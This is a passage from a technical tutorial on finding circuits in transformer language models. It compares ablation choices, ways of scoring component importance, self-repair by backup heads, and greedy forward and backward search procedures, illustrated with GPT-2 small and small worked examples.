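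A set also tends to work best with the ablation used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits by resampling activations from matched prompts. With resampling, the circuits reached 88 to 96 percent accuracy in the four larger models. With mean ablation, accuracy was between 14 and 68 percent across all five models, and with zero ablation it was near chance in the three largest. Mean ablation lowered accuracy much more than resampling did, the reverse of what Miller's team saw. This is probably because the matched prompts differed from the originals only in the last five of 21 tokens, so resampling left activations at the first 16 positions unchanged.

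Sometimes the choice of replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines models that learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. Removing the responsible heads returned the model to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. But that experiment removed only a few heads from an otherwise intact model. The greedy procedure removes nearly everything, so the replacement values can do harm in many more places.

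### What speaks for each choice

Zero ablation needs no reference prompts and removes the component's output entirely. Miller and colleagues recommend it when the question includes how the model knows that a name should come next, and mean ablation when the question is only which name. The results of zero ablation can be hard to interpret. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data, used it as a secondary check. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, when all other heads were zeroed, a comparison set of heads did better than the circuit on several languages, even though removing that set did far less harm than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

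Replacing activations with their means takes little compute, and the search can reuse the same stored values for every set it tries. The main objection is that the model may never produce the mean value. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges this but uses means anyway, because it was much harder to get circuits to work when activations were replaced with samples from other inputs. This choice is practical, but a circuit validated with means has passed the easier test.

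Resampling from matched prompts is the best way to isolate one distinction, such as which of two names is repeated. Haider and colleagues prefer it because the replacements push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas with zeros or means a search may assemble a new solution that the intact model doesn't use. Resampling requires a good matched prompt for every original, which is easy to write for sentences about Mary and John but may be impossible for less regular behaviour.

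Optimal ablation is the best-justified measure of a component's importance in theory, but it is poorly suited to greedy search. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so they would have to be retrained after every addition. Li and Janson judged this retraining intractable for Conmy and colleagues' step-by-step algorithm and instead used searches that train the constants and the selection together.

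Attention heads are the easiest unit to describe and take the least compute to search, provided that the researcher says what was done with the MLP blocks. Neurons make sense for finding out which part of an MLP block is responsible for its effect. Connections are necessary for any claim about the route information takes, and a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by cutting all the others.

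## Ranking components by importance

In the third and fourth steps, the researcher gives every component an importance score and sorts the components by it. The search then adds components in that order. Several different quantities are called importance, and they can produce very different rankings.

### Removing one component or restoring one

The score in the five steps is the drop. With m(S) still standing for the measure when only the set S is retained,

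drop(c) = m(all) − m(all except c).

This takes one run of the model per component plus one intact run, or 145 runs for the heads of GPT-2 small. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used the drop in a search very close to the five steps. They had retrained two language models to use far fewer attention links between tokens and wanted to know whether this made circuits smaller. They replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on an altered prompt and ranked the components by the effect on the logit difference. They then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked components that explained 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. The retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads than the originals.

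The opposite score is the gain from restoring one component when all the others are ablated:

gain(c) = m(only c) − m(none).

It takes the same number of runs. The drop and the gain can differ because components depend on one another, so their effects don't always add up. Suppose head A only identifies the repeated name, and head B uses this information to write the answer. Head B raises the lead of "Mary" by 3 with A's information and by 1 without it.

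| Head | Drop | Gain | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Head A has a gain of zero because the only component that could use its output is ablated. The same thing happens whenever all heads and MLP blocks are candidates. The ablated components have fixed outputs, so a single restored component can affect the logits only through its own output to the residual stream.

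Many researchers therefore use a less restrictive version of the gain. They run the model on an altered prompt, paste in one component's output from the original prompt, and let all later components respond. Head A's gain can then include its effect on head B. Zhang and Nanda used this method to search for heads that lower the correct name's score.

### Direct contribution to the logit

The last column of the table comes from the sum in the opening section, where each component adds its own term to the logits. For the logit difference, that term is

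direct(c) = (w_Mary − w_John) · c / s,

where c is the component's output at the last position, w_Mary and w_John are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two names, and s is the number by which the final rescaling step divides the stream. A single run of the model gives this score for every component.

The direct contribution takes the least compute to calculate and is the easiest score to interpret, but it leaves out a component's effects through later components. It also leaves out how those later components change their outputs when the component is removed, which is why Oskin found that removing the top terms lowered the logit by only about half their sum.

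Most researchers call this score direct logit attribution. Van Breda and Acar use the same name for the drop, so readers can't tell from the name alone which score a paper reports.

### Estimating the drop from gradients

Measuring drops one at a time is affordable for 144 heads, but GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections. Gradient methods score all of them together. The gradient of the measure with respect to a component's output is the rate at which the measure changes as that output changes slightly. If a is the component's output and a′ is its replacement, a straight-line estimate of the drop is

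drop(c) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a.

This method, called attribution patching, uses two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) to record a and a′, and one backward pass to compute the gradient for every component.

The estimate fails when the gradient at the original prompt isn't typical of the range between the original output and its replacement. Suppose the lead of "Mary" rises one for one with a component's output until the lead reaches 3.5, then stays flat. Replacing an output of 5 with 0 lowers the lead by 3.5. But the gradient at 5 is 0, so the estimated drop is also 0.

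Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the altered prompt and the original. EAP-IG, the usual version for circuits, blends the two prompts' token vectors in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani use five points. If the component's output at those points is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so the estimated drop is 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is much closer to the actual drop of 3.5.

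Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass but changes how that pass handles some operations. For a nonlinear function inside the model, it replaces the local slope with the ratio of output to input. At an input of 5, a function that levels off at 3.5 has a slope of 0 but a ratio of 0.7, which in this example gives exactly the right drop. RelP also treats each head's attention pattern as a constant, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. In the "Mary" and "John" task, this omits the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name.

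The costs for one prompt and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small are as follows, leaving out any runs needed to compute average activations.

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 145 | 0 |
| Gain | 145 | 0 |
| Direct contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | about 5 | 5 |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 |

For the three gradient methods, the number of passes stays the same however many components there are.

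The time saving is large in practice. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) searched for the "Mary" and "John" circuit on a single graphics processor. Attribution patching took 4 seconds, while Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over the connections, took 2,921. Both kept about 6 percent of the connections. The circuit from attribution patching had a logit difference of 3.13, compared with 3.48 for the one from Edge Pruning. When attribution patching discarded only the weakest connections and Edge Pruning chose among the rest, the search took 1,579 seconds and the logit difference was 3.42.

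Gu and colleagues found that attribution patching by itself missed some of the S-inhibition heads because their connections had low individual scores. But in *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that integrated gradients gave these heads an average rank of 6.8 out of 144. The better gradient may explain some of the difference. Scoring whole heads instead of individual connections probably matters too, since a head with many moderately important connections can have a high total even if none of them ranks near the top.

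### Signed and absolute scores

All of these scores can be negative. For example, head 10.7 pushes the correct name down, so its drop is negative. A signed ranking puts this head near the bottom, while a ranking by absolute value may put it near the top.

A signed ranking makes sense for finding a small set of components that produces the answer. An absolute ranking is suited to finding every component that strongly affects the answer, including those that make it less likely, so recovery can fall when the search adds them.

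Scores can also cancel when a researcher adds them across a head's connections, as they can across token positions. If two connections score 2 and −2, their sum is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 4. Zhang and colleagues describe summing the absolute values as the way to turn connection scores into head scores.

Scores based on KL divergence lose this information earlier. KL divergence counts any departure from the intact model's predictions as damage, so it can't distinguish a component that supports the right answer from one that opposes it.

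### One prompt or many

A component's score varies from prompt to prompt, so ranking components for a whole task requires combining their scores across prompts. Averaging can let a large effect on a few prompts outweigh a smaller effect on all of them. For example, a component that scores 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest averages 1, so it ranks above a component that scores 0.8 every time. Counting how often each component ranks near the top on individual prompts would favour the steadier one.

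Li and Subramani pooled components across prompts by taking the top 10 percent for each of 1,000 prompts and keeping those that appeared in at least half of the lists. With heads and MLP blocks as components, the pooled set covered a median of 88.6 percent of a single prompt's list when they scored by EAP-IG and 78.4 percent when they scored by RelP. With individual MLP neurons, it covered only about 4 percent, so it described almost no single prompt well.

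Pooling can even discard the components that determine the answer. Li and Subramani tested Google's Gemma 2 2B on the "Mary" and "John" task, using sparse-autoencoder features as components. Ablating the 256 features in the pooled set left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between prompts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each prompt's own list had at least 1,000 features, about four times as many.

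For heads and MLP blocks, it seems to matter less whether the scores come from a single pair of prompts or an average over many. Draye and colleagues based their main results on a single pair, then repeated the analysis with averages over many variants of each task and got largely consistent results.

### How far two rankings disagree

Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG directly with RelP on six tasks, using five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the "Mary" and "John" task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

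They measured agreement between the rankings with the Spearman correlation, which compares the positions of the components and ignores the sizes of their scores. If dᵢ is the difference between component i's positions in two rankings of n components, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and exactly reversed ones give −1. In a list of four, swapping the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives 0.6. The average correlation between the two methods' scores on the same prompt was only 0.36.

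For the circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, which for sets of equal size means sharing about 37 percent of their components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, or about 72 percent in common. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The overlap between methods was still well above chance, since two random selections of a tenth of the components would have an index of about 0.05.

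Much of the disagreement seems to be about MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, these blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the EAP-IG circuits, while the RelP circuits contained many more attention heads. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks, and a circuit with a tenth of the components would contain about 23. At that size, a method that nearly always ranks MLP blocks highest will select almost the same set for every task. This helps explain the high overlap between tasks, and the figures may not apply to a search that considers only heads.

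Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG scores with the absolute values of RelP scores, which may also have lowered the correlation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the two Llama models the correlations were higher, between 0.39 and 0.61, and the circuits still had a Jaccard index of only 0.15 to 0.45.

Li and Subramani tested the circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP by zeroing each one and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size and mix of components. The extra loss averaged 56 percent of the intact model's accuracy for EAP-IG and 11 percent for RelP. The gap favours EAP-IG, but its addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Removing those would probably ruin almost any behaviour, and the two remaining blocks were too few for a matched random set. The test also doesn't show whether a circuit can produce the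 answer by itself, because it only measures the damage from removing the circuit.

### A ranking that failed

Van Breda and Acar studied a part of their equation-writing transformer that has about 117 components. In the search from the opening section, they ranked these components by their individual drops, averaged over 100 equations. Restoring the first 50 did not help, and the model needed nearly all the components.

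That result was for the sine function, with means as the replacement values. The researchers' evolutionary search found much smaller sets that passed, one with 57 components when scored by accuracy and one with 52 when scored by the logit. Resampling instead of using means produced earlier improvements but still required many components. The results for the exponential function were similar.

The likely reason is that the ranking and the search test components under different conditions. A drop measures how much the intact model depends on a component, but the first components restored in the search have to work while nearly everything else is ablated. Like head A in the example, a component can be indispensable in the full model and useless without the components it works with.

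Van Breda and Acar's conclusion that the method is unsuitable for finding circuits is too strong as a general claim. Even their best circuits contained at least 40 percent of the components, so no ranking could have produced a very small set in this model. They attribute this density to the model's vocabulary of about 20 tokens, which is much smaller than a language model's. Their result does show that a high rank doesn't guarantee that restoring a component will help.

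### Rankings that survive rewording

A ranking may also depend on the wording of the prompts. Methods that compare an original prompt with an altered one are especially sensitive to wording, because the two prompts must differ only in the feature under study. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this dependence with a method that works without altered prompts.

The ranking method uses five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts per task. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for every paraphrase, then averages the five gradients for each prompt to cancel out effects of wording. For each layer, it uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the directions that the 100 averaged gradients share. It treats attention and MLP weights separately. A head's score is high if the gradients in its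 layer point in consistent directions and the head's own weights account for a large part of the shared directions. The ranking takes 500 forward and backward passes, which run in less than three minutes for GPT-2 small.

On the "Mary" and "John" task, the new method's top ten heads were all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, as were EAP-IG's. Further down, the new ranking was worse. Its average precision, which is higher when the 26 heads are nearer the top, was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the gradient methods that use altered prompts and about 0.18 for a random order. On a second model, Pythia-160M, the new method did about as well as those gradient methods on six of twelve tasks.

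These results show that the method finds many of the right heads without altered prompts. They provide less evidence about whether the ranking is stable. Increasing the number of paraphrases from 2 to 15 lowered average precision slightly, from 0.677 to 0.651, although more paraphrases should help if paraphrasing makes the ranking reliable. Ranking the heads twice, using separate sets of paraphrases, and comparing the two rankings would test stability more directly.

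### Choosing a score and checking it

The drop is the right score for finding the components the intact model depends on. The gentler version of the gain is better for finding components that can bring the answer back, and the direct contribution is best for finding those that write the answer into the stream. Only gradient methods are practical for scoring tens of thousands of connections. They are safest as a filter with a generous cut-off, followed by exact measurements of the components that remain.

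None of these scores guarantees a small set, so it is worth building the set under two rankings, with the same prompts, ablation, measure and threshold, and reporting the overlap. Suppose ranking by the drop gives a set of 10 heads in GPT-2 small, ranking by RelP gives a set of 12, and 8 heads are in both. The Jaccard index is then 8/14, or 0.57, compared with about 0.04 for random sets of those sizes. The second ranking takes three passes per prompt, and adding the heads back takes at most another 144 runs.

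The two scores should come from methods that are as different as possible, because similar methods can make the same mistakes. If the two sets overlap little and both reach the threshold, each is a sufficient subset, and the researcher has no good reason to present either one as the circuit.

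## What a one-at-a-time ranking misses

Ranking components by their individual drops works well if each component has roughly the same effect regardless of which others are present. This condition can fail in two opposite ways, and two components are enough to show both.

### Two components, three patterns

Suppose components A and B together raise the lead of "Mary" from a floor of 0 to 3. They could do this in three ways.

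| Pattern | Only A retained | Only B retained | Both retained | Drop of A | Gain of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects add up (additive) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the OR case, ablating A changes nothing because B still produces the answer, but restoring only A in a fully ablated model recovers the answer completely. In the AND case, ablating A destroys the answer, and restoring only A has no effect. The drops from ablating A and B separately add up to 0 for OR and 6 for AND, although ablating both together causes a drop of 3 in either case.

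The gap between the drop and the gain is the interaction:

drop(A) − gain(A) = m(A and B) − m(only A) − m(only B) + m(none).

The interaction is −3 for OR, 3 for AND and 0 for the additive case. Interactions between real components often fall between these values. The interaction is 2 in the previous section's example, where one head identifies the repeated name and another writes the answer.

Wang and colleagues used the OR pattern to explain why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either alone can produce the behaviour, a researcher who finds one can reproduce it without knowing that the other exists.

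### Which searches find which pattern

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for these patterns, which they call gates, among connections that feed the same component. They compared three types of search, each run in two directions. Noising starts from the intact model and ablates connections. Denoising starts from a run on an altered prompt and restores the original activations. All the searches found additive (ADDER) gates in both directions, but they differed on the other two types.

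| Search | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal, such as ACDC | All | Part | Part | All |
| Gradient estimates | All | None | None | All |
| Trained mask, such as Edge Pruning | All | Part | Part | All |

A greedy search that works by noising makes each removal permanent. Given an OR pair, it removes the first connection because doing so changes nothing, and then has to keep the second. The search order determines which of the two it keeps. Gradient methods score each connection with all the others intact, so both members of the pair score close to zero and the search discards both. Ranking by the drop has the same weakness, because the researcher puts each component back before ablating the next.

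Chen and colleagues also measured how pairs of connections affect GPT-2 small's output, using KL divergence. An AND pair had an effect of 0.50 with both connections in place, but only 0.02 or 0.04 with one. An OR pair had an effect of 0.28 with both and 0.27 with either one. An additive pair had an effect of 0.65 with both and 0.32 or 0.36 with one. These patterns look so clean partly because the researchers labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding one later head, while the AND gates tended to join heads with different functions.

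To address this, Chen and colleagues search in both directions, noising and denoising, and combine the results, which at most doubles the computation. They tested the method by removing the circuit from the model, since removing a more complete circuit should impair the model more. On the "Mary" and "John" task, removing a 200-connection circuit found with the gradient method left accuracy at 68 percent when the search used only noising, 49 percent when it used only denoising, and 46 percent when it used both. Denoising therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two directions can't identify other gates that may exist, such as XOR, where either component works alone but the two together cancel out.

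### Self-repair

An OR pattern can also arise from self-repair, in which later components change their outputs after an ablation and make up for part of the damage. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. They then searched the ablated model for heads that directly affected the answer and called the top eight "backup name movers", though only four of these closely resemble the original name movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that the network learns to tolerate damage.

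A model can compensate for an ablated layer even if it was trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained this way, ablating one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

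Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

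Some of this repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits, without any later component changing its output. If an ablation lowers the number that divides the residual stream from s to s′, then

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct contribution.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and s/s′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than the −0.5 expected without rescaling, so a 2 percent rescaling has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling restores around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average. Rescaling affects the logit difference much less.

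Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often did much of it, although the neurons differed between prompts.

### Three name movers and eight backups

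In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for how this affects individual drops. They set heads' outputs to zero in GPT-2 small on the "Mary" and "John" task. The intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57 on their prompts.

| Heads ablated | Sum of their individual drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
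| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual drops. For random sets of the same size, the individual drops roughly add up to the joint drop. The two groups do not form a perfect OR, because half of the lead survives without either of them.

In the intact model, the name movers' direct contribution to the lead is 2.52. When Gong and colleagues ablated them, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose by a similar amount, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the eight backups account for only about half of the compensation among the heads.

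### Scoring components after a removal

Conditional co-ablation is a way of finding such backups. The researcher supplies a set P of components already known to matter, and the method measures how much more each remaining component matters once P is gone. For a component c, let δ(c) be the change in all the logits from ablating c in the intact model, and let δ(c | P) be the change from ablating c when P is already ablated. Then

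score(c) = size(δ(c | P)) − size(δ(c)).

The size of a change v is its variance across tokens, weighted by each token's probability p(t) in the intact model and averaged over prompts:

size(v) = Σ p(t) (v(t) − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the weighted average of v. Adding a constant to every logit therefore counts for nothing, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little.

δ(c | P) is the effect behind the drop when P is empty, and the effect behind the gain when P contains every other candidate. Conditional co-ablation tests a case in between, where P contains some but not all of the other candidates.

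If P contains only one component, the difference between δ(c | P) and δ(c) is the interaction between that component and c, with the sign reversed because δ measures a loss. If P contains the three name movers, the difference is the sum of seven interactions: c with each name mover, c with each pair of them, and c with all three. These equalities are exact for any model because they only rearrange differences between runs. Measuring the whole sum for all 141 remaining heads takes 283 runs per prompt, while measuring only the pairwise interactions takes 567.

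### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a score based on the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a useless component. In a simplified version of their construction, q is 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup has activation b, an irrelevant component has activation n, and both activations are 1 in the intact model. The lead of "Mary" is

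3 × [q + (1 − q) × b].

With q = 1, the lead is 3 whatever b is. Ablating the backup or the irrelevant component changes nothing, the gradient is 0 for both, and their activations are equal, so any score calculated from these quantities ranks them equally. But with q = 0, the lead is 3b, so ablating the backup removes all of it, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. It covers only scores that treat each component separately. Comparing components in the intact model can reveal more. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers, and recovered the backups almost as well as with the conditional score.

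They measured recovery by ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |
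| Conditional score | 0.941 |

The conditional score placed four of the eight backups in its top eight and six in its top 20, while ranking by individual ablation placed none in the top 20. Individual ablation's score of 0.603 means that the backups were slightly above the middle of its ranking on average, although Gong and colleagues describe them as near the bottom. Replacing outputs with means instead of zeros raised this figure to 0.753 for individual ablation and to 0.974 for the conditional score.

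Two checks suggest that the conditional score detects a real relationship between the backups and the name movers. Holding the rescaling fixed raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40.

The evidence beyond this task is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the ten highest-scoring heads along with the known set did more damage than ablating ten random ones. Choosing the ten by individual ablation did even more damage in three of the eight.

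### The effect on greedy extraction

In GPT-2 small, the name movers directly supply nearly all of the lead, but their individual drops average only 0.10, or 4 percent of the lead, so any head with a drop of 0.11 would rank above an average name mover. In a perfect OR pair, either component can supply the whole answer alone, so each has a drop of 0 and ranks below every component with any positive drop.

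The adding stage then has to restore all those minor components before it reaches either member of the pair, so the set ends up too large, as a six-component example in the next section shows. Recovery jumps when the search restores one member, and if that meets the threshold, the search stops without adding the other. AND pairs cause less trouble for a ranking by the drop because both members rank high, and recovery stays flat only until the second one is restored.

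Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, because it only has to find the right components, not measure their effects precisely. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate may leave them in the circuit, and the main risk is to borderline cases. Their argument is reasonable when repair is partial. But in Gong and colleagues' experiment, the net effect of ablating the name movers was only 11 percent of their direct contribution, and an underestimate that large can move the most important heads well down the ranking.

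A researcher can look for the problem by comparing each head's drop with its direct contribution. A large contribution with a small drop suggests that other components compensate when the head is ablated. Ablating all such heads together and rescoring the rest should then show which components are compensating.

### Whether backups belong in the explanation

One could object that an account of the intact model should leave out dormant backups. The name movers produce the answer in that model, and what another head would do in a damaged one is a separate question. Rushing and Nanda offer some support for this objection. They warn that ablation can create internal states that no prompt would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

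The objection is sound for a component that does nothing in the intact model, as long as the explanation makes no claims about what happens when parts are removed. But the backup heads in GPT-2 small are partly active in the intact model. They directly contribute 0.57, more than a fifth of the intact lead, and Rushing and Nanda report that they also copy names in other kinds of text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair comes from components that were already active, rather than from dormant ones. They studied four language models judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activations to their activations on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured how later components responded.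 A dormant backup's response should stay flat until the loss reaches some level, but the responses were close to straight lines. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that they could test on the "Mary" and "John" task followed such a line, and all seven supported the answer more as the name movers' signal weakened. The researchers conclude that these components were already opposing the signal, and that they oppose it less when ablation weakens it.

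The response is also gradual in Gong and colleagues' data, where weakening the name movers by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent increased the size of the backups' outputs by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent. But a linear response doesn't prove opposition, because a helpful head that gradually takes over would produce one too. The backups' direct contribution is positive even in the intact model, which fits gradual takeover at least as well as opposition. Either way, these heads respond to the name movers during normal operation, so an account of the intact model should mention them.

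Greedy extraction builds the retained set while most of the model is ablated, which is when backups take over. If a backup ranks above the name movers, restoring it may push recovery past the threshold before the search reaches them. The resulting set would then include a head that did little in the intact model and omit the heads that contributed most to the output. This is a form of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for the same result. A researcher who wants to exclude backups therefore has to identify them first.

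## Adding and removing components to build the set

Restoring components in the order of a fixed ranking is risky because of OR and AND patterns. A researcher can instead re-score the components after every addition, or start from the full model and remove components one at a time.

### Six components

Components A to F produce a signal made up of four parts:

- 4 if A or B is present (having both adds nothing),
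- 3 if C and D are both present,
- 2 if E is present,
- 1 if F is present.

The full model gives a signal of 10 and the floor is 0, so an 80 percent threshold requires a signal of at least 8. No three components give more than 7, so the smallest set that reaches the threshold has four. One such set is A, C, D and E, which gives 9.

| Component | Drop when ablated alone | Gain when restored alone |
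|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 |

### Taking a prefix of a fixed ranking

```
score every component once
sort the components from highest score to lowest
S = empty set
while recovery(S) < threshold:
    add the next component on the list to S
return S
```

Sorting by the drop gives the order C, D, E, F, A, B, and sorting by the gain gives A, B, E, F, C, D. Both rankings have ties between C and D and between A and B, but swapping tied components does not change the size of either set.

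| Components restored | Ranked by drop | Recovery | Ranked by gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0% | A | 40% |
| 2 | C, D | 30% | A, B | 40% |
| 3 | C, D, E | 50% | A, B, E | 60% |
| 4 | C, D, E, F | 60% | A, B, E, F | 70% |
| 5 | C, D, E, F, A | 100% | A, B, E, F, C | 70% |
| 6 | | | all six | 100% |

The drop ranking needs five components because F comes before the OR pair, A and B. The gain ranking needs all six. It puts B second, although B adds nothing once A is present, and puts C and D last.

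### Re-scoring after each addition

Forward selection measures every remaining component again after each addition and restores the one that helps most at that point.

```
S = empty set
while recovery(S) < threshold:
    for each component c outside S:
        measure recovery(S with c added)
    add the component that gave the highest recovery
return S
```

The table shows how much each component would add to the signal in each round.

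| Round | Signal so far | A | B | C | D | E | F | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A (tied with B) |
| 2 | 4 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | E |
| 3 | 6 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | F |
| 4 | 7 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | B, C or D |

Re-scoring fixes the problem with B, whose gain falls to 0 once A is in the set. It doesn't help with C and D, because neither helps until the other is present. The search therefore stalls at 7, with B, C and D tied, and the outcome depends on which it adds next. If it adds C or D, the other adds 3 in round 5, and the search ends at 10 with five components. If it adds B, it still needs both C and D and ends with all six.

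Exact ties are rare in a real model, but near-ties are common, and small measurement errors then decide which component is added next. In this example, a researcher who stops when no single addition helps would never reach the threshold. Testing pairs at that point would reveal that C and D help together, but the set would still end up with five components because it already includes F. With three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads restored, there would be 9,870 pairs to test.

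### Removing components instead

Backward elimination starts from the full model and repeatedly removes the component that it can best do without.

```
S = all components
repeat:
    for each component c in S:
        measure recovery(S without c)
    choose the c whose removal leaves the highest recovery
    if that recovery is below the threshold: return S
    remove c from S
```

This time the table shows the signal that would be left after each removal.

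| Round | Signal so far | A | B | C | D | E | F | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | A (tied with B) |
| 2 | 10 | – | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | F |
| 3 | 9 | – | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | – | none |

The search ends with B, C, D and E, which give 9. Four components is the true minimum. Removing B instead of A in the first round would have left A, C, D and E. Backward elimination handles both patterns here because C and D are both present from the start, so their value is visible, and because the loss from removing B rises from 0 to 4 once A is gone.

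### What each rule costs

The totals below are the number of model runs per prompt for n candidates and a final set of k. Each includes one run for the intact model and one for the floor.

| Rule | Runs | Six-component example | 20 heads out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix of a fixed ranking | n + k + 2 | 13 or 14 | 166 |
| Forward selection | kn − k(k − 1)/2 + 2 | 22 or 23 | 2,692 |
| Backward elimination | n(n + 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 + 2 | 17 | 10,252 |

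Backward elimination is practical for the heads of a small model, but it would take more than 500 million runs per prompt for the roughly 32,500 connections in GPT-2 small.

Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, used this rule on image classifiers, but removed a set number of heads instead of stopping at a threshold. One version scored each removal by averaging the model's accuracy and its ability to detect unfamiliar kinds of image. The heads it selected overlapped by only 25 percent with those selected by a gradient score. Without retraining, models pruned by backward elimination also got worse more slowly than those pruned by the gradient score as more heads were removed. Re-scoring may explain part of this, but the two methods also had different targets, since the gradient score measured only effects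 on the training loss.

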